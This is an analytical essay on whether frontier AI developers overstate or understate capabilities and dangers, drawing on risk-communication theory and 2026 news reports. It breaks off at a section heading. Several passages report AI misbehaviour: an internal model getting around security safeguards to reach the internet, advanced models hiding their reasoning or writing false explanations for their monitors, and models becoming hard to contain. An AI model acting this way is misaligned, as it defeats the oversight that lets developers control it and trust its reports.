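# When AI developers understate or overstate capabilities to manage public reaction

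## What overstating and understating mean, and how risk messages spread

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are also the main source of information about them. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a model, its staff decide which tests to run, which results to publish and how to describe them. Investors, regulators and journalists rely largely on that account. Some critics say the companies exaggerate because an astonishing or alarming product attracts money. Others say they play down what they know because alarm also attracts regulators. Some people think the companies mostly report what they see.

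The argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for a 2023 summit, defined them similarly. Outsiders can rarely settle any of these accusations, because doing so requires knowing what a company knew when it spoke.

### How a developer learns what a model can do

Developers start testing a model before training ends, using snapshots saved along the way. They also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards (the trained refusals and filters meant to stop misuse). Staff run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, ask specialists to try to extract dangerous help, and use the model in their own work. A system card, the document a developer publishes with a model, reports its tests, limits and safeguards. Staff's experience with the model can outweigh its benchmark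 scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, concludes that the model could not replace the company's researchers, mainly because staff had used it heavily and it did not seem close to doing so.

Even developers don't know everything their models can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its test results as a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal more capabilities. According to the UK government paper, users often find abilities that testing before release had missed.

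Outside testers see even less. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house. It gave METR, an independent evaluation group, ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR said it did not aim to verify whether the model stayed within any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

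That is generous by the field's standards. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access depends on the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. It is often "black-box", meaning testers can send inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) describes the same shortage of access, information and time. It proposes three standard levels of access, so that a company claiming outside review would at least have to specify which kind.

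The problem only partly goes away at launch, when anybody can try the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an account of independent tests of an earlier Claude model, describes how the safeguards interfered with the tests. The model refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a testing company, and the less restricted version was not publicly available. Most researchers can't afford to rebuild a model to check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art system at hundreds of millions of dollars, and adds that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell.

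There is a reasonable case for some of the secrecy, because a full account of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, recommends that developers withhold such details from the public but show them to an independent body, which then publishes a statement vouching for them. Without such an arrangement, a reader on launch day can check the scores on public benchmarks for the version on sale, but must trust the company about the rest.

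### Judging a claim by the evidence at the time

An overstatement is a claim stronger than the developer's own evidence supported when it was made. An understatement is a claim weaker than that evidence supported, including when the developer weakened it by omitting or delaying information. Both definitions depend on what the developer knew at the time, not on what happened later.

Suppose a developer tests a model thoroughly, finds no sign that it can design a pathogen, and reports that. If a user gets the model to design one a year later, the developer was wrong but did not understate anything. Similarly, a warning can be a false alarm, meaning that the harm it warned of does not follow, without being an overstatement. When someone honestly and correctly gives a one-in-ten chance of disaster, no disaster will follow nine times out of ten.

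A developer could try to exploit this rule by running no tests, so that it has no evidence to understate. But missing evidence supports only "we do not know". A company that says "the model poses no such danger" after a few easy tests has understated the danger, because it claims more certainty about safety than those tests support. It could accurately say "we found no sign of it in these tests".

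### Capability and danger are separate claims

A capability claim is about what a model can do, and a danger claim is about what harm it could cause and how likely that harm is. A test result can support a capability claim almost directly. A danger claim also depends on who can use the model, whether they or the model itself would attempt the harmful act, whether the safeguards hold, and what defences stand in the way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failures, says that a demonstration that a system can complete a task gives little indication of when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether the surrounding conditions permit any harm.

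So an announcement can overstate one of the two claims and understate the other. For example, a developer's tests might show that its model finds security flaws in old, neglected software but mostly fails on well-maintained software, and its testers might get past the safeguards in an afternoon. Each announcement in the table below misrepresents this evidence in a different way.

| | Overstates the danger | Understates the danger |
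|---|---|---|
| **Overstates the capability** | "It can break any software on earth, and no country's power grid is safe." | "It finds flaws in any software, and our safeguards rule out misuse." |
| **Understates the capability** | "It spots only trivial bugs, but releasing it could black out whole countries." | "It helps programmers tidy their code and raises no new security concerns." |

The top right cell, where a company overstates what its product can do and understates the risk, deserves the most attention because it suits a company with something to sell. Anyone who asks only whether a company "hypes" its models will miss this combination, since the company exaggerates the models' abilities but not their risks.

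### How a true result can mislead

A developer can overstate or understate a model's capabilities without reporting a false number, most simply by selecting which results to publish. It can run many tests and publish only the flattering ones, or run one test on several variants of a model and report only the best score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, includes a question about how evaluators deal with "file-drawer" risks, meaning results that nobody publishes. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier findings that companies had tuned variants to particular benchmarks, or had compared their own new scores with competitors' outdated ones. Those cases concerned general ability, and the worry is that the same habit will spread to safety tests.

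Wording can have the same effect. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers sometimes describe a model as "above human average" without defining which humans. The average for undergraduates is a very different standard from the average for practising virologists.

The timing of a claim matters because the model keeps changing. A score may come from a snapshot that differs from the released model, or it may be correct for the released model while staff are already using a better one. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column, the big labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, so they are often warning about progress that outsiders cannot observe. A related problem arises with staged disclosure, the release of the facts of an event in several statements over time, because each statement can be accurate even though the early ones leave out the worst facts.

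A capability score also depends on the test conditions, above all on whether the safeguards were on. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, with an expert baseline of 80%. The model scored 63.33%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers, the score was 90.00%. The higher figure is an upper limit, since the model might have got some of the refused questions wrong. OpenAI published both scores, and a reader who saw only one would be misled about how much was known.

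An invented case shows how far the choices can stretch a single result. A developer builds ten simulated company networks, with nobody defending them, and has its model try to break into each one four times with safeguards off. Of the 40 attempts, 8 succeed, spread over five of the networks. The developer repeats the 40 attempts with safeguards on, and the model refuses every time. A contractor then finds a way around the safeguards in two days. Here are four announcements the company could make:

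1. "Our model broke into half of the networks we tested it on." This is true if one success in four tries counts as breaking in. Most readers will picture a model that succeeds every other time, when it succeeded one time in five.
2. "Our model failed in four attempts out of five." Also true, and it sounds like a weak model. But an attacker can usually try again. Against a network where each try has an independent one-in-five chance, ten tries give an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰).
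3. "The version we are releasing completed none of the attacks in our tests." True of those 40 attempts, and it leaves out the contractor. Even without the contractor, zero successes in 40 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.
4. "With safeguards off, the model succeeded in 8 of 40 attempts on undefended simulated networks. With safeguards on it succeeded in none, but a contractor got past the safeguards in two days. We have not tested it against defended networks."

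Only the fourth statement lets a reader reason about danger, and it would be better if it added that, with so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the 20% success rate runs from roughly 10% to 35%. The other three are literally true, so they count as misstatements only if a claim is judged by what an ordinary reader would take from it. That seems the right test, though people could disagree about close cases. By that test, the first overstates the capability, the second understates it, and the third understates the danger.

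### What happens after the announcement

A developer can choose its words but can't control how people interpret them. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wanted to explain why some hazards that experts rate as minor provoke enormous public reactions while some major ones provoke hardly any. Their framework borrows from communications theory, in which each transmitter between a source and a receiver strengthens some parts of a message and weakens others before passing it on.

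The process begins with a signal, which may be an accident, a leaked report, a scientist's finding or a press release. The signal then reaches what the framework calls amplification stations: the scientists who assess the risk, the institution that manages it, the news media, activist groups, public agencies, and groups of friends and colleagues. People at each station select part of what they receive, interpret it, attach values to it, check it against the views of those around them, and pass on their own version. Four features of the information affect how much the signal grows: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what images it calls up. Heavy coverage amplifies the signal even when the coverage is accurate. Open disagreement between experts tends to raise doubts about whether anybody understands the hazard.

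The public's response to an event depends largely on its signal value, meaning what the event seems to foretell. A train wreck can kill many people yet cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or genetics laboratory may cause great alarm if people take it as a sign that nobody is in control and worse will follow.

Those responses have effects of their own, which Kasperson and colleagues compare to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. The ripples first reach the direct victims or the first group to hear the news, then a company or agency, and in more extreme cases the rest of the industry or other fields with similar problems. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation, but it devastated the plant's owner and brought stricter regulation and greater public opposition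 to the whole nuclear industry. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of all producers' Vacherin then fell by more than 25%.

Amplification occurs when media, officials and social networks make a risk seem larger, or its effects spread further, than the original signal would. Attenuation occurs when people weaken or ignore a risk signal. The 1988 examples of attenuation are indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) restated both ideas with radiation as the main case.

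Kasperson and colleagues argue that amplification sometimes corrects experts who have considered only deaths. They deny that there is one "true" risk which the public then distorts, and they don't treat amplification as another word for hysteria. They called their framework fledgling and left later researchers to test it.

The framework fits AI announcements well enough. The system card or interview is the signal, and journalists, researchers on social media and legislators are stations. A demand for new laws after one company's incident is a ripple that reaches its competitors. But the framework's cases come from nuclear power, chemicals and food, where there was usually a physical event that outsiders could investigate, whereas many claims about AI's dangers concern harms that have not happened. An AI developer also occupies several stations at once, because it assesses the risk, manages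 it and sells the product. The 1988 paper noted that a press release from the nuclear industry is believed much less than a statement from an independent scientist.

### The two parts of trust

Trust is willingness to rely on a speaker, based on judgements of both competence and honesty. A speaker can have one without the other. A forecaster who misses storms but admits every miss is honest but not very good at forecasting. If a company's engineers fully understand a defect and its press office hides it, the company is competent but dishonest.

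The distinction appears in Kasperson and colleagues' list of events with high signal value, although they do not offer a theory of trust. When a regulator or company official resigns on grounds of conscience, people may conclude that the managers are concealing the risks. When waste leaks from a hazardous site, they may conclude that the managers are not in control. The list also includes a reassurance. When regulators announce that a contaminant in the water poses only a very low risk compared with other risks, people may conclude that the regulators do not care about those who will be harmed. The paper offers these pairings as illustrations, without measurements to support them.

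The same act may increase one part of people's trust in an AI developer and reduce the other. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and on September 22 it corrected the scores on a set of health tests that it had misconfigured. A reader could reasonably think better of the company's honesty and worse of its testing. Only experiments can show which reaction is stronger.

### Reading an effect size

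Experiments of this sort usually show two groups of people different messages and then compare their answers. Researchers often report the result as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation):

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

For example, one group might read an announcement that admits doubt while another reads a confident one, and both rate their trust in the company from 1 to 7. If the averages are 4.6 and 4.3 and the standard deviation is 1.5, *d* is 0.3 / 1.5, or 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that a random member of the higher group gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. At 0.5 the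 figure is about 64%. The groups' ratings overlap heavily in both cases, so you can infer almost nothing about a single reader from a small effect, though it may matter for a message that reaches millions.

An experiment with more participants measures *d* more precisely. With 100 people in each group, an observed *d* of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.48, so there may be no effect. With 1,000 in each, the interval narrows to about 0.11 to 0.29. The choice of participants also affects *d*, because *d* depends on how much their answers vary. Among students who mostly agree with each other, with a standard deviation of 1.0, the same shift of 0.3 points would give a *d* of 0.3.

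## Whether warnings of danger are advertising or sincere

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly warned that systems like theirs could escape human control while both prepared to sell shares to the public. Whether they meant these warnings became one of the main disputes about AI that year. Researchers can test how people react to a warning, but no experiment shows whether the executive who gave it was sincere.

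### The case that the warnings are advertising

Claiming that AI is dangerous usually implies that it is capable, because a weak tool couldn't end civilisation. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), the communication professor Michael Serazio reasons that if AI can wipe out humanity, it can surely handle your work emails, and that companies absorbing so much capital need to be selling the most powerful technology in history. He doesn't accuse anybody of lying. A warning can help sell the product, "intentional or not", even when the risk is real.

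Few industries could advertise their products by warning of danger. The risk of a meltdown doesn't make a nuclear plant's electricity more valuable. With AI, the danger and the usefulness overlap, because both programmers and criminal hackers can use a model that finds flaws in software.

Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety. He told VandeHei in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (2026) that the technology has plateaued and that the labs train the frightening behaviour into their models. He says talk of doom props up valuations before share sales and gives the labs time to build something that matches the hype. His evidence is his own years of building such systems.

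Other critics think the warnings are meant to shape the law. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would sideline its competitors, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP report in The Star. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued much the same. Regulation is known to have this effect in other industries, since a safety audit that costs every company the same amount hurts a small company more than a large one.

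Nicolas Kayser-Bril argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that the warnings serve to keep regulation away. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. He compares AI executives to the American cigarette executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. AI executives, he says, instead point to enormous future threats, which make present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, some executives called for a moratorium on new models, but none of them observed it. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the warnings of extinction and praising the industry's voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed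 to weaken much of the Act.

That order of events fits his theory, but he offers no document or witness to show what the executives intended. He thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked than agreed on it in secret. His theory is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's. The two could both be true if the companies want strict rules for future models and lax ones for today's products. But then a strict law and a weak law would both count as proof of the plot, so critics should say in advance which rules they expect a company to support.

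Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, shares the worry about present harms. She says in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of extinction distracts from dangers such as military AI, which armed forces already use to kill people.

When a company withholds a model because it says the model is too dangerous to release, outsiders can't check whether that is true. Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre in Santiago de Compostela, complains in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) that secrecy and a lack of public investment leave academics unable to monitor the leading companies. He sees no basis for saying that an existential risk is imminent, but he thinks AI's abilities justify concern about cybersecurity.

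### What the developers answer

VandeHei reports that OpenAI and Anthropic insist their fears come from private testing and from models Sharka has never seen. That is plausible, but Sharka can't check it. Outside evidence, however, counts against his claim of a plateau. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

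The developers also point out that they have been giving these warnings for years. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before he co-founded the company. OpenAI has called since 2023 for an international authority that could limit the growth of AI capability. Those warnings came well before either company filed to sell shares.

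Many employees of AI companies share their executives' fears. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes a real risk that capabilities will accelerate beyond human understanding or control. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research, because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing alone. But the statement dates from July 2026, after the June filings, when many of the signatories probably held shares or options, so it can't show that they gave this warning before they could profit from it.

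Amodei argues that companies should speak up because society can oversee AI better if they publish detailed analyses of the risks. Kayser-Bril's comparison with tobacco tends to support his argument, because the cigarette companies became notorious for disputing that their product was dangerous. A company that believes its product could kill people behaves worse if it keeps quiet than if it says so and happens to profit.

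Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, doesn't believe AI threatens humanity's existence, but he says the labs should shut down if they really can't contain their models. Dellinger reported the remark in *Jensen Huang Says if AI Companies Can't Contain Their Models* (2026). Amodei replies that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how carefully. He calls a general halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first and because he thinks AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed AI could be built safely.

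RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), put illustrative numbers on this reasoning. If things have an 80% chance of going well when your company leads and a 60% chance when a rival does, dropping out doubles the risk of disaster, from 20% to 40%. So a company can fear its own product and keep building it without contradiction. The argument depends on the company's flattering belief that it is safer than its rivals. An insincere company would make the same argument, so making it is weak evidence of sincerity.

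### Truth, belief and profit

The two sides are often answering different questions: whether the warning is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker profits from it.

Suppose a roofer tells you that your roof is about to fail and offers to replace it for $20,000. He profits if you believe him, but he may still be right. He may also be honest but mistaken, having seen so many bad roofs that he now sees damage in sound ones. He could even be lying about a roof that, unknown to him, really is rotten. Someone still has to inspect the roof to find out its condition, even if you know how much he charges.

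A warning of danger is weaker evidence of fear when the speaker stands to profit from it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that you initially think an AI company's executives are equally likely to fear their model or not. Executives who fear it would issue a public warning 90% of the time, and those who don't would issue one 80% of the time because they expect it to attract investors. Hearing the warning should then raise your estimate that they fear the model from 50% to only about 53% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)). If executives who didn't fear the model had nothing to gain and would warn only 10% of the time, the same warning would raise your estimate to 90%.

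A profit motive makes a warning weaker evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. Someone who decides that a warning is pure advertising should go back to what they believed before they heard it. Unlike Serazio, Sharka is not careful about this distinction.

A sincere warning can still be wrong. People who fear AI may be more likely to join a company whose founders fear it, and once there they talk mainly to each other. A thousand sincere signatures from such a group are weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements. Profit can also affect belief without anybody lying, because it is easy to think a model is extraordinarily powerful when your savings depend on it.

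The critics have interests of their own, though that doesn't make them wrong. Sharka sells a product that competes with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and so does Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral. Mensch argues that the safety debate hides failures in how companies build and deploy their systems, according to International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Huang sells chips, and a slowdown in AI would probably mean fewer orders.

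### What a costly signal has to cost

A company can easily issue a warning it doesn't mean, so it makes more sense to look at what the companies do. A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not mean it. The usual example is a long warranty on a used car. A dealer who knows the car is bad would lose money on the repairs, so offering the warranty is evidence that he thinks the car is good in a way that praising it is not.

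For an AI company, call the cost of a cautious act *C* and the benefit of looking responsible *B*. A company that means its warnings also values the reduction in risk, by an amount *V*. It will act if *B* + *V* is greater than *C*. A company that doesn't mean them will act only if *B* alone is greater than *C*. The act therefore separates the two only when

*B* < *C* < *B* + *V*

Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $1 billion to any company, sincere or not, and a sincere company also values the extra safety at $2 billion. Both would accept a delay that cost half a billion, so accepting it doesn't show which kind a company is. Only the sincere company would accept a delay costing $2 billion. Neither would accept one costing $4 billion, so refusing a very expensive precaution doesn't prove insincerity. This is hard to apply in practice because outsiders know none of these amounts.

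The test also applies only to belief. A company can pay a fortune to guard against a danger that doesn't exist.

### Warnings around the share sales

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It had just raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic races toward a Wall Street debut with a confidential SEC filing* (2026), and had released a new model the same week. Within days it also published a paper on AI that builds its own successors and proposed a coordinated suspension of frontier development, on condition that no competitor took advantage. The next week OpenAI, which had also filed to sell shares, predicted that such AI would arrive by March 2028 and suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary.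 Stan, in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026), reported the warnings alongside the launches and filings of the same fortnight. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, said the talk of a slowdown came across to him as "pre-IPO marketing", meant to soothe a public backlash.

The June statements required almost no sacrifice, and Anthropic's proposal committed it to nothing unless every rival joined, so they don't show sincerity. The timing isn't good evidence of insincerity either. Both companies were releasing models every four to six weeks and raising money often, so a warning in almost any month would have fallen close to a launch or a funding round. To use the timing as evidence, a critic would have to show that the warnings became stronger or more frequent as the sale approached, compared with earlier years.

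Marcus's explanation suggests that the warnings should fade once investors have paid, but Anthropic's did not. The company's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion, and eleven days later Amodei published his essay calling for an industry slowdown and more regulation. That counts somewhat against the idea that the warnings were only for the sale. It doesn't show that Anthropic lost money by giving them, since shareholders evidently didn't punish the company, whose share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. ABC News gives no reason for the rise, and one day's trading can't establish one. OpenAI can't yet provide a similar test because it has put off its listing until 2027, according to AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026).

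Both sides could also cite Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to possible shareholders. It devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX's devotes 38 of more than 250, as Ortutay noted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). The risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase Nolan quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). But US rules require companies to disclose such risks, and a company that has listed a danger is harder to sue if it happens, so an insincere company with good lawyers would have written much the same pages. The section's length is also weak evidence. In the word counts that Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), Anthropic's risk section was the longest at 69,800 words, but the second longest,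 at 50,400, came from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company.

### Models kept from sale

Keeping a finished model off the market seems to cost a company more than publishing an essay warning of danger, because the company gives up sales. OpenAI did it for a time with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Outsiders rarely see the details that determine how much such a decision costs. The company may lack the computing power to serve everybody, or may earn good money from a few chosen customers, and it can still use the model for its own research. It also gets publicity for claiming that its model is too powerful to sell, and the public cannot test that claim.

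Withholding a model is weak evidence of sincerity by itself. It becomes stronger if the company clearly had buyers and the capacity to serve them, and if it lets independent testers examine the model, which a company that had invented the danger would want to avoid. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "given up revenue" at many points for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that in some cases it had little choice.

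### The delay in training Anthropic's next model

Amodei announced in the November essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. This matters for the test because even a company with no deeper fears might pause after an incident. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

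Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Against a rival three months behind, six weeks is nearly half the lead. Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), reports that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

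Amodei's number measures time lost in a race, while Lifland's is an estimate of when a dangerous capability will arrive. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can make up most of the lost progress. Customers might still get the next model six weeks late, and Anthropic would lose what they would have paid in the meantime. But if it ends up only a few days behind where it would have been, the lasting harm to its competitive position is small. Lifland's estimate therefore makes the delay look less useful as a safety measure and, unless the lost sales are large, less convincing as a signal of sincerity.

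It is also unclear whether the delay was real. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time refining those models, as it would have done anyway. Nobody outside the company can rule that out. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a public pretence. That seems reasonable, and it means a false announcement would put the company's reputation at risk even if the delay itself required no sacrifice.

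Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Forecasts suggest this is a larger concession than it sounds. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland's group expects a median delay of about two weeks to the full automation of that research, and about four weeks to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The wait applies to every new frontier model, so the delays add up, and they would hurt Anthropic most when the race with its competitors was closest.

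### Acts that would tell the two views apart

Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Extending it while a competitor was selling a better model would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than the original six-week delay, because the company would be visibly losing customers. Dropping the 14-day wait at the first sign of competition would be evidence against sincerity.

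Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants rules to hobble its rivals can be checked against the rules it supports. In the November essay, Amodei asked for mandatory outside testing and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days on frontier models. He also wants to keep existing liability for harm and let states pass stricter safety laws in most areas. Rules on frontier models would burden Anthropic at least as heavily as smaller companies, which doesn't fit Sacks's charge. But Anthropic risks little by asking for a law while the president shows scant interest in passing one. Its lobbying when a particular bill is close to a vote will be more informative.

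*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued publicly that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants. Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic with a similar warning in September. Someone who has given up the job has less reason to advertise the employer's product, so these departures are better evidence that insiders believe the danger is real than anything a chief executive says, though they don't show what the executives themselves believe.

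Anthropic's decision to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, may be the most useful step so far for judging whether its warnings are sincere. Amodei says they have begun work. They could find out when the next training run was really due to start, and whether staff describe the models in private as they do in public. A company that was making up its fears would have good reason to keep such people out or to control what they may publish.

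## Whether developers say less than they know

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but tell colleagues privately that they are afraid. He also denied that the industry's warnings were a marketing stunt. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted his post and a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research and said Coxon was correct. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

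Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he wasn't accusing it of hiding a particular finding. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he didn't think the company was currently cutting corners on safety. Hubinger's reply also complicates the charge of understatement, because he publicly put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at over 10% while still working there.

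### Reasons to say less

Fear of a backlash is developers' most obvious motive for saying less than they know. In September, Axios described the labs as "in full panic" because the public disliked AI and hated data centres. Their worst case was that both political parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. Coxon's warning then drew 142 million views, and within two days members of Congress from both parties were calling for new rules, so executives could see that speaking frankly can lead to calls for regulation.

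Companies also have to think about lawsuits. If a developer writes that one of its models helped testers plan an attack, and a customer later uses the model for a real one, the victims' lawyers will quote the document. A general warning in a prospectus, by contrast, makes a company harder to sue. So a cautious lawyer would encourage broad warnings and discourage specific ones.

The same company can seem to exaggerate and understate AI's dangers at once, perhaps because some claims expose it to regulatory action more than others. The claim that "AI could kill everyone" concerns the whole industry's future and gives a regulator no grounds to act against one firm. Disclosing that "the model our staff are using this week got around its restrictions" would give a regulator those grounds, so a company could make the first claim publicly for years and still not disclose the second.

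Competition gives developers a reason to hide capabilities as well as dangers, because a rival that learns something is possible knows where to focus its effort. Investors give them reasons both to reveal capabilities and to hide them. Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) that, before their planned share sales, OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk.

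Finally, a company may withhold findings because they would help criminals or hostile governments. Security is the only one of these motives that most of the public would accept, so a company acting on another motive has a reason to cite security instead.

### Models the public hasn't seen

A *Scoop* article published on 24 November (Mills, 2026) cites sources who say that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

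A system card covers the model a company sells. It can be accurate throughout even while the company uses its most capable, and perhaps most dangerous, model internally without a card.

But a company with a better model in-house understates its capabilities only if it leads people to think that the public model is its best, or that the internal one is less capable than its tests show. Anthropic disclosed an internal model in an August 2026 risk report, which described a "Model 2" that brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work (tasks the model carries out by itself over many steps) and generating data. Anthropic said the improvement was smaller than the earlier one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. It had no plans to release Model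 2, and called it one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains.

The August report describes a modest gap, while Mills's sources describe a very large one. Both could be right, because the gap may have widened after the report. Her sources also spoke of recent breakthroughs that shocked researchers. If so, a disclosure about internal models goes out of date within months, and even a half-yearly report would leave outsiders with the wrong picture most of the time.

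### What staff told Axios

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain or control. Researchers used to monitor a model partly by having it write out its reasoning, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false explanation for the people checking it. Some insiders think this can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would make the gap between internal and public models permanent.

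An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson disputed what the employees said about the models.

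That makes the report more credible, though it has the usual weaknesses of anonymous testimony. Two dozen people are a tiny share of the two workforces, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. An anonymous survey of everyone with access to the models would easily settle which.

The insiders also disagree about their bosses. Several of Mills's sources think executives are out of touch with how severe the risks are, whereas Coxon says executives share the fear and hide it. If executives don't grasp the danger, their calm public statements are sincere but could still understate the company's evidence, which includes test results that its chief executive hasn't absorbed. Executives who are out of touch need better information from their staff, but those who hide their fear need a reason to be candid.

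### When the published tests don't support the conclusion

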